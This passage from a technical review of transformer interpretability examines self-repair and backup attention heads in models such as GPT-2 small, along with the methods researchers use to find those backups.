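Even so, induction has some redundancy. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (a different Wang from the lead author of the IOI study), gave GPT-2 small a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict the second block well only by copying from the first. Fixing the outputs of the five known induction heads at their averages removed 60.8% of this copying ability. Fixing those five and 25 others removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of 30 heads. About a third of the ability therefore remained when only the five main heads were fixed but was lost when the other 25, which had little effect individually, were fixed too. The experiment does not show whether those 25 heads contribute more once the main ones are fixed, as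 backups do, or contribute the same amount all along.

In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, Gong and colleagues removed a set of primary induction heads and searched for other heads whose ablation then did more damage than before. In all eight, adding these heads to the induction circuit improved it more than adding the same number of random heads. A function can therefore have backups even when ablating its primary heads makes the behavior much worse.

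## What produces the compensation

An ablation can leave a model's output almost unchanged for several reasons, and only some of them count against premise 2. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two toy networks. In both, a component x normally passes on an input signal u, so x = u. A later function f adds its own output, giving y = x + f.

In the erasure network, f = −x, so the later function cancels whatever x writes. In the self-repairing network, f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise. Setting x to zero changes the output of neither network. The output y stays at 0 in the erasure network and at u in the self-repairing network, where f supplies the signal when x is zero. Only the self-repairing network has a second pathway that could carry a behavior, but a researcher who measured only the total effect of ablating x could not tell the two networks apart.

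Language models contain partial versions of both, along with effects that are purely arithmetic. The usual measurements of self-repair add these together, so a result of 70% self-repair does not mean that a second pathway can supply 70% of the behavior.

### Later heads that pick up an unfinished task

Backup heads are the closest thing to a network that repairs itself. Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation for them, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, many layers each improve a rough guess at the next token, carried in the residual stream, rather than preparing inputs for one particular later component. There is good evidence that models build their predictions gradually, and they can stay fairly accurate without their last layer.

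Under this hypothesis, earlier heads write a signal that a name needs copying, and several later heads can copy the name. The earliest of these copies it and probably also writes a signal that the task is complete, which keeps the others mostly inactive. If researchers ablated that head, the original signal would remain in the residual stream without the completion signal, so a later head would copy the name.

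Rushing and Nanda took the residual stream that the name movers read and fed it to the backups, which began copying names. The stream therefore already contains what the backups need before the name movers act, and something written in between normally suppresses this copying. The experiment can't identify what does so because, as Rushing and Nanda note, the swap is equivalent to zero-ablating every attention head and MLP layer in between, not only the name movers.

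Another experiment tested whether an individual head's output signals that its task is done. It added the head's output to the residual stream that feeds the same head, then ran the model again. In GPT-2 Medium, this lowered the direct effect of head 21.1, and adding three or five times the output lowered it further, as would be expected if the output were a completion signal. However, the direct effect of other heads increased, and some heads showed a mixture of both responses, so the signal is not a general feature of attention heads.

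The backups attend less to a name once the name movers have predicted it, but it is still unclear what they respond to. *Copy Suppression* reports that the prediction itself, the part of the residual stream that raises the name's logit, does not have a large effect on self-repair. The backups seem to respond mainly to something else that the name movers write.

Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis. If most tasks stayed open until some head completed them, most functions should have backups, but previous token heads and induction heads seem to have little self-repair. The backup induction heads that Gong and colleagues found weaken this objection somewhat. Some functions, such as S-inhibition, also need several heads working in sequence, and a model can't easily repeat such a sequence in layer after layer. Rushing and Nanda accept that many heads may not work iteratively. The hypothesis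 is most plausible for simple functions that one head can perform in a single step, such as copying a name.

Whatever activates them, backup heads give the model a second pathway only for the last step of the IOI circuit, writing the name. In Gong and colleagues' diagram of the circuit, the name movers and backups form parallel routes from the right name to the output, but both depend on the same duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads to work out which name is right. If a prompt failed to engage those earlier heads, the backups would lose their signal too. Premise 2 is therefore false for the last step, but the backup name movers are no evidence against it for the earlier steps.

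### Copy suppression

The two negative name movers compensate by subtracting less. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explain why, using head 10.7 in GPT-2 small as their main example. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The researchers call this copy suppression.

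Copy suppression describes most of what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. The researchers sampled from the 5% of completions on which the head had the greatest effect, and 80% of the sample fit the pattern. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

The head suppresses a prediction that other components have already made, so it suppresses less when that prediction is weaker. On IOI sentences, ablating the name movers removes most of the prediction of the right name, so the negative name movers stop suppressing it. McDougall and colleagues divided the change in each later head's direct contribution by the total change across all later heads. By this measure, the two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

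This fits reasonably well with Gong and colleagues' measurements, in which heads other than the eight known backups supplied about half of the compensation. If 39% of the repair comes from heads that suppress the answer less, then a second pathway, in which heads start promoting the answer, can account for at most 61%.

Copy suppression therefore resembles the erasure network. A head that only suppresses what others have copied cannot produce the answer alone, so its presence does not make premise 2 false. However, Wang and colleagues found that after the ablation, head 10.7 began to shift the logit difference slightly toward the right name, whereas a head that merely stopped suppressing that name would contribute nothing. Head 10.7 may have been suppressing the competing name instead, which would also raise the logit difference.

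### Anti-erasure in MLP neurons

MLP layers also cancel some of what earlier components write. In Rushing and Nanda's example, an early component adds x to the logit of the correct token, and a later component responds by adding −0.7x, so together they contribute 0.3x. If researchers ablate the early component, the later one has nothing to cancel and its contribution also goes to zero. The logit falls by only 0.3x, although the early component's direct effect was x, so the formula gives 0.7x of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

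The example depends on a causal link between the two components. If an earlier component caused both contributions, ablating the positive one would leave the negative one in place, and there would be no repair.

To find the neurons responsible, Rushing and Nanda ablated head 10.11, which comes just before the final MLP layer in Pythia-160M. They selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most, then the neuron that compensated most on each token. In most cases, this neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so measuring only its total output would have missed these neurons' opposite effect.

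A few neurons often produce much of the compensation. The final MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet on more than 40% of the tokens where head 30.8's direct effect was largest, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of what the head had contributed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer also change a little, with many of the changes cancelling out.

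The neurons that compensate also vary from prompt to prompt. For head 10.11, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Identifying these neurons on a few prompts would therefore not reliably show which ones compensate on the next. This may be one reason the amount of self-repair varies so much between tokens.

Anti-erasure is not a second pathway, for the same reason that copy suppression is not. It is less certain that anti-erasure explains all of the compensation in MLP layers. In three of the four models that Rushing and Nanda examined this way, the strongest compensators were typically neurons that had been suppressing the correct token. In the fourth, Llama-7B, this was true only of the strongest one. Some of the others may have promoted the correct token more strongly than before, which would be closer to what a backup does.

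### Rescaling after the last layer

Some self-repair involves no change in any head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a scale factor proportional to the vector's length. This step is part of LayerNorm, or of a simpler version called RMSNorm in models such as Llama. If an ablation makes the final vector shorter, the model divides by a smaller number, so everything that remains in the vector has a larger effect on the logits.

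The simplest case is a head in the last layer of a model such as Pythia, where attention and MLP layers run side by side and nothing comes after that head except the rescaling. Let S be the scale factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it. With the old factor, the new logit would be logit + ΔDE, where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Using the new factor multiplies this by S/S′. Subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

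Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

In a made-up example, the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 to the logit and increases the lost direct effect to 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50. The difference of 0.29 counts as self-repair, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's direct effect.

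Ablation tends to shorten the vector because components often write in similar directions, especially when several predict the same token. Replacing the removed output with one from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length. Rushing and Nanda checked this for head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. S/S′ was above 1 on about 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

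Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure they treat as a rough indication. The estimate covers only the tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest, and it depends on their choice to limit each token's value to between 0% and 100%. The figure is a share of the head's direct effect, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of the self-repair.

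Rescaling has a much smaller effect on the logit difference. The same 2% change that adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 would add only about 0.05 to the logit difference of 2.57 in Gong and colleagues' IOI experiment, so rescaling can't explain why GPT-2 small still gives the right name a higher logit there. Rescaling also can't explain the compensation in Chinchilla, because McGrath and colleagues held the scale factor fixed when they measured each layer's direct effect.

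Rescaling is the clearest case of a side effect among these mechanisms. Apart from any constant terms, it multiplies every token's logit by the same number. This can make the model more confident in an answer that other components produce, but it can't change which token ranks first.

### Redistribution inside an attention head

Compensation can also happen within a single head. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of self-repair caused by the softmax, the function that turns a head's attention scores into weights. These weights add up to 1, so lowering the weight on one position raises the weights on others.

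Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two positions that hold the same information. If researchers remove either score alone, its weight moves to the other position, and the head's output stays the same. Each score looks unimportant, although the head needs at least one of them. Edin and colleagues find that ablation and gradient-based methods therefore underestimate every component that contributes to such scores.

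This is real redundancy, but it is in the text the head reads. The same head still produces the output, so a head-level circuit does not need another head. However, the circuit may be incomplete, because a discovery method could leave out earlier components that helped set the hidden scores.

### Explanations from training

Rescaling is built into the architecture. Copy suppression improves the model's predictions by correcting overconfident copying, although McDougall and colleagues don't know why models learn to correct it in this way. The backups are harder to explain. McGrath and colleagues point out that the hydra effect protects a model against a kind of damage that never occurs in use, so it looks like a waste of parameters.

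Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout was responsible for the compensation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network learns not to depend too heavily on any one part, which would encourage backups to develop. But McGrath and colleagues found the hydra effect in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout or any similar method that skips layers at random. Copy suppression also appears in models trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small.

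McGrath and colleagues propose "natural dropout" instead. Each training step changes all of a model's weights at once, and a change that helps one component may occasionally break another. A model that could tolerate such failures would perform better during training, even if they never happened afterward. They stress that this is a conjecture. Confirming it would require evidence that components break during training and that backups form in response.

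The backups may also be less wasteful than they appear, since Rushing and Nanda observed some of them moving names in more general text. If these heads are useful elsewhere, training could preserve them even if they gave no protection against failure.

Another possible cause is weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examines transformers after grokking, a sudden shift from memorizing the training examples to solving the task in general. Once the model solves the task, weight decay becomes the main force on its weights and spreads them across all the equivalent solutions. This happens because the penalty depends on the squares of the weights. One weight of 1 adds a penalty of 1, whereas two weights of 0.5 can do the same job with a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. This is a good explanation for duplicate components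 that always share a job, but it does not explain why a backup head would contribute little until another head fails.

The most detailed theory comes from Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*. It traces the hydra effect to the structure of text. For example, a document might have an overall topic, and each paragraph a narrower subject that depends on it. Different paragraphs then provide separate evidence about the same topic, and a model has to combine that evidence to predict the next word well.

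In the theory, z is the hidden topic and x₁ to xₘ are separate pieces of text. The evidence combines as a sum:

log p(z | x₁, …, xₘ) = log p(z) + e₁ + … + eₘ − log p(x₁, …, xₘ),

where eᵢ is the evidence from piece i. Rohweder and colleagues assume that the training updates for different pieces of evidence barely interfere with one another. Under that assumption, gradient descent tends to develop separate components for them. Several components then help to predict the same thing, even though nothing in training rewards the model for having spares.

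The last step assumes diminishing returns: each additional source of evidence adds less to the final score. Rohweder and colleagues conclude from this that ablating one of the components should not, on average, lower the correct token's score at all. The experiments don't support a claim this strong, since the repair in Chinchilla and the larger Pythia models was only partial.

Diminishing returns alone would predict only partial compensation. Suppose that two components each supply 1 unit of evidence and the score is the square root of the total. Ablating one lowers the score from 1.41 to 1, a drop of 29% rather than the 50% expected if the score were proportional to the evidence.

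In the theory, the other components' outputs also stay fixed when one is ablated, and the compensation comes from how a later stage combines them. This fits duplicates that are always active better than backup heads, which change their own output.

The experiments suggest that the structure of the training data affects self-repair, whether or not the theory correctly describes how. Rohweder and colleagues trained small transformers on two kinds of artificial sequences with similar surface statistics, only one of which had a hidden variable shared across each sequence. The hydra effect was significantly stronger in the models trained on sequences with the shared variable. In a larger comparison, the effect appeared in a model trained on text from a grammar with nested structure and in OLMo-1B, which was trained on natural language. It did not appear in a model trained on text in which each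 word depends only on the few words before it.

Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this theory to help explain why their discovery method found different circuits for the same copying task. If a model has several adequate routes, small differences between prompts could determine which one the method keeps. But they acknowledge that their results don't show that the model has several independent routes, because many slightly different diagrams could also describe a single mechanism. They write that researchers would need to ablate several of the circuits to tell these possibilities apart.

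## Why comparing circuits misses backups, and which tests find them

When any one of several pathways is enough to produce the right answer, ablating them one at a time can miss all of them. Suppose a model has two pathways, A and B, that each compute the right answer independently. The last layer gives that answer if at least one pathway supplies it, which makes the arrangement a logical OR. In the table, 1 means the right answer and 0 means no answer.

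| Pathways ablated | Score | Change from the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | none |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | −1 |

Ablating either pathway alone has zero measured effect, so a researcher who stopped there would conclude that neither matters. The faithfulness test would not correct the mistake, because a circuit containing only A reproduces the behavior perfectly with B ablated, and so does a circuit containing only B with A ablated. Two research teams could publish faithful circuits for the same behavior that share no components. A team that found A on a thousand different prompts would still have no reason to suspect that B exists, and premise 2 would be false.

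### The completeness test

Wang and colleagues used an OR like this one to explain why they also require completeness. Let C be the circuit, M the whole model and K any set of components in the circuit. For each K they calculate an incompleteness score,

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|,

where C \ K is the circuit without K, M \ K is the model without K, and F is the average logit difference. A circuit is complete if this score is small for every possible K. Faithfulness is the special case in which K is empty.

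In the OR example, suppose C is pathway A. Removing A from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty, so it scores 0, while the model still has B and scores 1. The incompleteness score is 1, the largest possible value, even though the faithfulness gap was zero.

Nobody can check every K for a realistic circuit, because even the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets, each whole class of heads, and ten sets from a greedy search that built up K step by step to maximize the score.

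The circuit passed the random and class-by-class tests, with small scores throughout. It failed the greedy search, which found sets with scores as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference of 3.56. The match with the circuit's 87% faithfulness is a coincidence. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues did not determine why their effect was so large. Heads outside the circuit mattered a great deal once certain heads inside it were removed, but the score is an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether they helped or hurt.

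A second, simpler circuit left out the backup name movers and the negative name movers, yet its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. A researcher who chose between the two on faithfulness alone would have picked the one without backups. Removing heads at random or class by class easily showed that this circuit was incomplete, because the model did much better than the circuit after losing the same heads. But the greedy search found similarly large scores for both circuits, so adding the known backups fixed the failures that simple tests could find but left the worst cases about as bad.

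The greedy result is strong evidence against premise 2, that the circuit contains everything that can carry the behavior. It is much weaker evidence about what the model will do on ordinary prompts, because the search looked for the most damaging combinations among millions, and there is no reason to expect an ordinary prompt to disable one of them.

### Why more prompts do not help

Completeness tests remove parts of the circuit, but most circuit discovery methods measure each component with the rest of the model intact. Gong and colleagues prove that such measurements cannot always distinguish a backup from a head that does nothing.

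Their proof constructs a small example. Here is a version with invented numbers. A primary head normally adds 2 points to the score. Let q be 1 when the primary head works and 0 when it doesn't. Two other heads, b and n, are both active on the prompt, each with an activity of 1. The score is

2 × [q + (1 − q) × b].

Head b is a backup, and head n does not appear in the formula at all.

| Heads ablated | Score |
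|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| b | 2 |
| n | 2 |
| Primary | 2 |
| Primary and n | 2 |
| Primary and b | 0 |

While the primary head works, q is 1 and the term containing b vanishes. Heads b and n then have the same activity, and ablating either one changes nothing. Their gradients, which measure how the score responds to a tiny change in each head, are also both zero. Any method that rates heads using only activity, ablation effect and gradient must therefore rate b and n equally. These measurements differ between the two heads only after the primary head is removed.

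Testing more prompts does not solve the problem. If the primary head works on every tested prompt, q is always 1 and b always looks like n, so finding the same circuit on ten million prompts provides no more evidence about b than finding it on ten. The agreement does show that b did not take over on those prompts. A prompt on which the primary head failed could reveal the backup, but the circuits would no longer agree on that prompt.

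Attribution graphs have a similar limitation. They leave out a feature that would become active only after another one failed, because it has no influence to trace. Comparing graphs from many prompts won't reveal such a feature if it is missing from all of them.

The proof shows that this can happen, not that it usually does. It assumes the backup has no effect in the intact model, but GPT-2 small's backup name movers contribute a little even when the name movers are working. It also covers only scores computed from a single head's activity, gradient and ablation effect. It doesn't cover other measurements, such as where a head attends or which heads tend to be active together, and both of these are informative on the IOI task.

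### Conditional co-ablation

The example suggests an obvious test, which is to remove the primary heads and see which other heads start to matter. Gong and colleagues call their version conditional co-ablation. For each candidate head u, they calculate

growth(u) = E(ablating u after removing the primary heads) − E(ablating u in the intact model),

where E is the size of the resulting change in the model's output. The subtraction matters because some heads are important all the time. Such a head has a large effect in both conditions, and its growth may be close to zero.

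To measure size, they use

E = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²,

averaged over prompts. Here vᵢ is the change in the logit of word i, pᵢ is the probability the intact model gives that word, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Changes to likely words therefore count more, and a change that raises every logit equally counts for nothing. The method needs no right answers. It took about six seconds on GPT-2 small and six minutes on Llama 3.1 8B, using one GPU.

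Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads by growth. They checked the ranking against the eight known backups using ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. Guessing gives 0.5. Because all eight backups are in layers 9 to 11, a method can score well just by ranking late heads higher, so Gong and colleagues repeated the comparison within those three layers.

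| Score used to rank heads | Removes the name movers? | All layers | Layers 9–11 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | No | 0.603 | 0.691 |
| AtP*, a gradient method | No | 0.665 | 0.739 |
| Activity that rises and falls with the name movers' | No | 0.93 | 0.776 |
| Attention to the right name | No | 0.96 | 0.788 |
| Change in direct contribution | Yes | 0.971 | 0.887 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Yes | 0.941 | 0.909 |

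The proof applies to the first two scores, which do poorly. But the next two detect traces that real backups leave in the intact model, although much of their success comes from picking out late layers. Measuring attention to the right name also requires knowing what the backups are supposed to do, which a researcher studying an unfamiliar behavior would not know.

The comparison somewhat favors methods that remove the name movers, because Wang and colleagues identified the eight backups that way. Gong and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with five weak name-copying heads that they had selected from the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444. This is reassuring, but single ablation was bound to do badly on heads chosen partly because they contribute so little.

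The ranking also depends on which heads the researchers remove, not just on how much damage the removal does. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage caused by removing them, the size of the change in the output, and their depth in the model. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

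This makes the test specific, but it is also the test's main limitation, because a researcher has to know the primary heads already. Supplying only one of the three name movers still gave a score of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered it to 0.74. Removing only the primary heads may also miss a second backup system that responds only when the first backup has also failed.

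A ranking with a high ROC-AUC can also have many errors near the top. Only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were known backups, and the top 20 contained six. Some of the others may be backups that Wang and colleagues missed. But growth measures only how much a head's effect increases, whether or not the head helps. For each of the eight known backups, less than 1% of the measured effect lay in the direction that separates the right name from the wrong one, so a head's high rank could have little to do with the choice between names.

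The score also cannot distinguish a dormant backup from a duplicate that is always active. In the OR example, removing A raises B's effect from 0 to 1, even though B behaves as it did before. This is not a problem for premise 2, because either kind of head can produce the behavior without the circuit.

### Whether the heads it finds complete the circuit

Gong and colleagues next asked whether the top eight heads repair an incomplete circuit. They compared how much the circuit and the whole model each lose when the name movers are ablated. For a circuit without backups, the two losses differed by 0.47 points. Adding the eight heads cut the difference to 0.24, slightly better than the published circuit's 0.30. Adding eight random heads instead gave a difference of 0.50.

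This is a much easier test than Wang and colleagues' greedy search, because it considers only one set K, the name movers. A circuit can also match the model's response to this ablation without containing the components that produce it. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by their effect after the name movers were ablated, without subtracting the effect in the intact model, the difference fell further, to 0.18. But only one of the eight heads chosen this way was a known backup, and preventing them from reacting to the ablation barely hurt the model's performance.

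Gong and colleagues therefore also ablated the eight heads along with the name movers and compared the result with ablating the name movers and known backups. The logit differences were 0.99 points apart on average, compared with 1.24 when random heads replaced the eight selected ones. The 0.99 gap is large next to a normal logit difference of 2.57 and only modestly smaller than the gap with random heads, although they describe the result as a close match.

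The evidence from other models is mixed as well. In each of eight other models, conditional co-ablation chose ten possible backup induction heads to ablate along with the four strongest induction heads. Ablating all 14 reduced the models' ability to continue a repeated sequence by 1.9 to 22.5 times as much as ablating the four with ten random heads. The method clearly beat chance, with an average of 6.7 times the random-head loss, but AtP*, which looks only at the intact model, did about equally well, with an average of 6.9. Qwen2.5-7B, where each method scored above 22, raised both averages considerably. One explanation for the similar results is that many of these models' spare induction heads are always active, so a researcher could find them without removing the primary heads.

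A further check on GPT-2 small measured how much repair each head carried after the removal of name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads or duplicate token heads. Growth predicted this in the right direction in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. The method is better at identifying heads that might carry repair than at estimating how much each one matters.

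### Freezing the suspects

Once researchers have a list of possible backups, they can ablate the primary heads and freeze the candidates at their normal outputs, as Gong and colleagues did with the known backups. A large additional loss shows that the model relied on how the candidates responded to the ablation, but it does not prove that they are backups. Freezing the eight heads that AtP* ranked highest caused an additional loss of 1.36 points, more than twice the loss from freezing the known backups, although none of the eight was a known backup. Freezing the eight heads whose activity most closely followed that of the name movers caused a loss of 1.97 points.

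Negative name movers may explain some of this, because a frozen one keeps suppressing the right name at full strength and so lowers the logit difference. When Gong and colleagues chose heads by their change in direct contribution, they repeatedly selected negative name mover 10.7, and freezing it caused a drop of 1.62 points. Freezing therefore finds heads whose response supports the behavior, whether they take over the work or stop suppressing the right name.

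A small loss is ambiguous too, since other heads may compensate when the suspects can't.

### Designed joint ablations

Researchers who do not know which heads are primary can ablate many different combinations and look for effects that don't add up. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, treats this as a problem of working backward from a limited number of measurements. Let aᵢ be 1 if component i is ablated and 0 if it isn't. The change in the output is then approximately

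change = Σ xᵢaᵢ + Σ Γᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ,

where xᵢ is the effect of ablating component i alone and Γᵢⱼ is the extra effect of ablating i and j together. In the OR example, both single effects are zero and the pair effect is −1. An equation without pair terms can't represent that model however many ablations a researcher runs.

Measuring every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads separately would mean testing 10,296 pairs. If only a few pairs matter, each experiment can instead ablate many components at once, and a fitting procedure can identify the pairs that explain the results. Erramilli tried this on an artificial system with 64 components, 2,016 possible pairs and only four real effects, two of them from pairs. Between 64 and 72 combined measurements were enough to find the pairs and accurately predict the effects of new combinations. Methods without pair terms explained less than half of the variance,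 even with 256 measurements.

For GPT-2 small, Erramilli used the published groups of heads instead of searching for them. On one IOI template, ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463 points, and ablating the backups lowered it by 0.350. If the effects were additive, ablating both groups would lower it by 0.813 points. It fell by 1.869, about 1.06 points more.

Heads that aren't backups can also produce an excess like this. Across eight prompt formats, the excess was 1.83 points for the name movers and *negative* name movers, compared with about 1.08 for the name movers and backups. Ablating the negative name movers alone raised the logit difference by 2.27 points. Ablating both groups together raised it by only 0.14, because little of the right name's signal was left for the negative name movers to suppress. The resulting excess has the same sign as a backup's, but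 the negative name movers can't supply the answer.

Once the name movers are gone, the two groups have opposite effects when removed. Removing the backups lowers the logit difference by a further 1.41 points on the template above. Removing the negative name movers still raises it, by 0.44 across the eight formats. Researchers therefore need to look at the individual results as well as the size of the interaction.

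Pair terms also miss effects that require three or more ablations. For example, they would miss a backup that responds only when all three name movers are ablated. GPT-2 small's backups respond more gradually, and Gong and colleagues found that a pairs-only version of their score reached a ROC-AUC of 0.927, close to the full method's 0.941. But Erramilli found a three-way effect among the IOI groups of 0.32 points under mean ablation and 0.60 under zero ablation. Searching all of GPT-2 small's heads for three-way effects would mean checking 487,344 sets.

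Some behaviors can be predicted well without pair terms. In Qwen2.5-7B, Erramilli found that single effects alone explained 98.3% of the variance in a measure of refusal under new interventions, and adding pair terms brought no detectable improvement. This is evidence against strong redundancy among the components and interventions tested, but a backup outside that set would not have affected the result.

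### Restoring components and correcting gradients

Activation patching can also find both branches of an OR when used to test sufficiency. The test starts from a corrupted prompt on which neither pathway supplies the answer, and restoring either A or B alone brings the answer back. Researchers often call this denoising, and they call the reverse, which tests necessity, noising.

Neither noising nor denoising is enough by itself. If a behavior needs both A and B (an AND), noising finds both and denoising finds neither. Gong and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who show that standard discovery methods can omit OR-like paths and that combining noising with denoising can recover them.

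The combination works well for pathways that are always active, but it may miss dormant backups. Denoising copies a head's output from a run in which the primary heads were working. If the backup wrote almost nothing in that run, copying its output will restore almost nothing. Researchers would first need to record the backup's output with the primary heads ablated, which again requires knowing which heads are primary.

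Gradient methods can miss a head's direct effect when later heads cancel it. These methods estimate the effect of ablating every component from a forward and a backward pass, which takes far less compute than ablating each one. If a head adds 1 point directly and causes later heads to subtract 0.9, its gradient reflects only the remaining 0.1. AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues introduced in 2024, includes a correction called GradDrop. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution, so that a cancellation involving the blocked layer no longer hides the head's direct effect. GIM, the method from Edin and colleagues discussed above, addresses the corresponding distortion inside an attention head.

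These corrections help researchers find primary components whose importance self-repair has hidden. They help much less with dormant backups, because those have little influence in the intact model to recover. On the IOI task, AtP* placed none of the eight known backups in its top eight. Gong and colleagues then computed AtP* before and after removing the name movers and took the difference, which raised its ROC-AUC from 0.665 to 0.938. The same step raised the uncorrected gradient method from 0.650 to 0.911. Comparing the intact and damaged models therefore matters much more than the formula used to score the heads.

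### Reading a head's function from its weights

A head's weights are the same whether or not it is active, so they can reveal an ability that no tested prompt has triggered. MAPS, the method from *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, combines a head's output weights with the model's vocabulary to calculate which output tokens the head would promote for every input token. To test for name copying, it measures how often the head, given a name, would promote that name above all other tokens. MAPS classifies the head as performing this function if it does so for at least 15% of the test pairs.

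Besides the name movers and negative name movers, the method found 25 heads in GPT-2 small that have similar functions and that earlier analyses had not reported. The paper suggests that some may be active in circuits for related tasks. The 25 heads are reasonable candidates for backups, but a head's ability to copy a name does not show that it would start doing so if the name movers failed.

The method can also select heads to ablate together without first dividing them into primary and backup. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads with the highest scores for a function, including any that might have been inactive on the test prompts, reduced accuracy on a name-copying task from 100% to 24%. Removing the same number of random heads left it at 100%. The drops were often smaller in Llama 3.1 models, so heads that the method missed, or components other than attention heads, may contribute more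 to the behavior there.

The chief weakness of MAPS is that it examines only what a head writes and ignores the weights that determine where it attends. A head that could copy names perfectly is no use as a backup if it never attends to the right name. For name copying, MAPS scores correlated at 0.95 with the heads' actual output in Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia 12B, the correlation was 0.86 when each head had to attend only to the word in question, and 0.57 when it could attend freely. MAPS also cannot describe functions that don't reduce to pairs of tokens, such as passing on a position. S-inhibition heads rely heavily on position, so MAPS would be poorly suited to finding backups for them.

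### A search that found no backup

A circuit may also have no backups, and one study looked for them directly. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) examined how models predict whether a sentence should continue with a living thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with one like "storm". The study found circuits for this distinction in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, each with a faithfulness of at least 85%.

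Punzo and colleagues then deleted each circuit's connections and ran the same discovery method on what remained. If a compact second circuit existed, this search might have found it. The best circuit it found had a faithfulness of 0.04% in GPT-2 small and less in the other three models. When they deleted only the 20 most important connections, the best remaining circuits had a faithfulness between 1.6% and 5.6%.

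In IOI, ablating the name movers leaves GPT-2 small's preference for the right name largely intact, but ablating the top 20 connections in the animacy circuits eliminated almost all of the normal behavior. Ablating other sets of 20 highly ranked connections did far less damage. In Qwen 3 4B, for example, ablating the top 20 reduced faithfulness to 1.5%, while ablating any other set tested left it at 58% or higher.

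This is good evidence that the four models have no strong, compact backup that the same method could find on the same prompts. Punzo and colleagues claim no more than that, noting that a backup could be spread over more connections or appear only with a different objective or different data.

The experiment's design leaves other possibilities open. The researchers ablated connections by replacing their activity with that from the paired sentence, which calls for the opposite kind of word. This removed the evidence for "engineer" but also inserted evidence for "storm", so a backup would have had to overcome that evidence as well as supply the missing signal. Mean ablation would have been a gentler test.

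The deleted connections may also have included some that any backup would need. The first MLP layer was among the most important parts of the core circuits, especially the connection that feeds the input into it. A second pathway that began with that layer would also have lost its input. The backup name movers also depend on earlier heads, so a search that deleted the whole IOI circuit could miss them too.

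Finally, the search may have been unable to detect a dormant backup. It tested each candidate circuit by copying activity from the original sentence into a run on the paired one. If the researchers recorded that activity while the main circuit was working, a dormant backup would have contributed little to it, just as in ordinary denoising. To rule out such a backup, they would need to measure the remaining components again with the main circuit ablated.

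Some evidence also suggests that the circuits leave out parts of the models that help handle animacy. Punzo and colleagues tested the circuits and the full models on sentences from another dataset, with names of people, places and organizations as the possible continuations. The full models chose the right kind of continuation 84% to 94% of the time, compared with 5% to 52% for the circuits. Part of this gap may exist because the researchers fitted the circuits closely to the original task. Still, other parts of the models must contribute on these sentences, and the search for backups, which used only the original prompts, did not reveal them.

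## Whether backup pathways take over on unmodified inputs

Almost all the evidence that backup heads take over comes from models that researchers have damaged, whereas premise 3 is about intact models given new prompts. Rushing and Nanda raise the most serious objection to applying that evidence to ordinary use, which is that an ablation can put a model into an internal state that no input could produce. Because training never prepared the model for such states, its response may reveal little about what it does in deployment. They first assumed that self-repair was intentional, but then found that part of it was a side effect of the final rescaling. They warn that other cases of self-repair may also be side effects.

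### Internal states that no input produces

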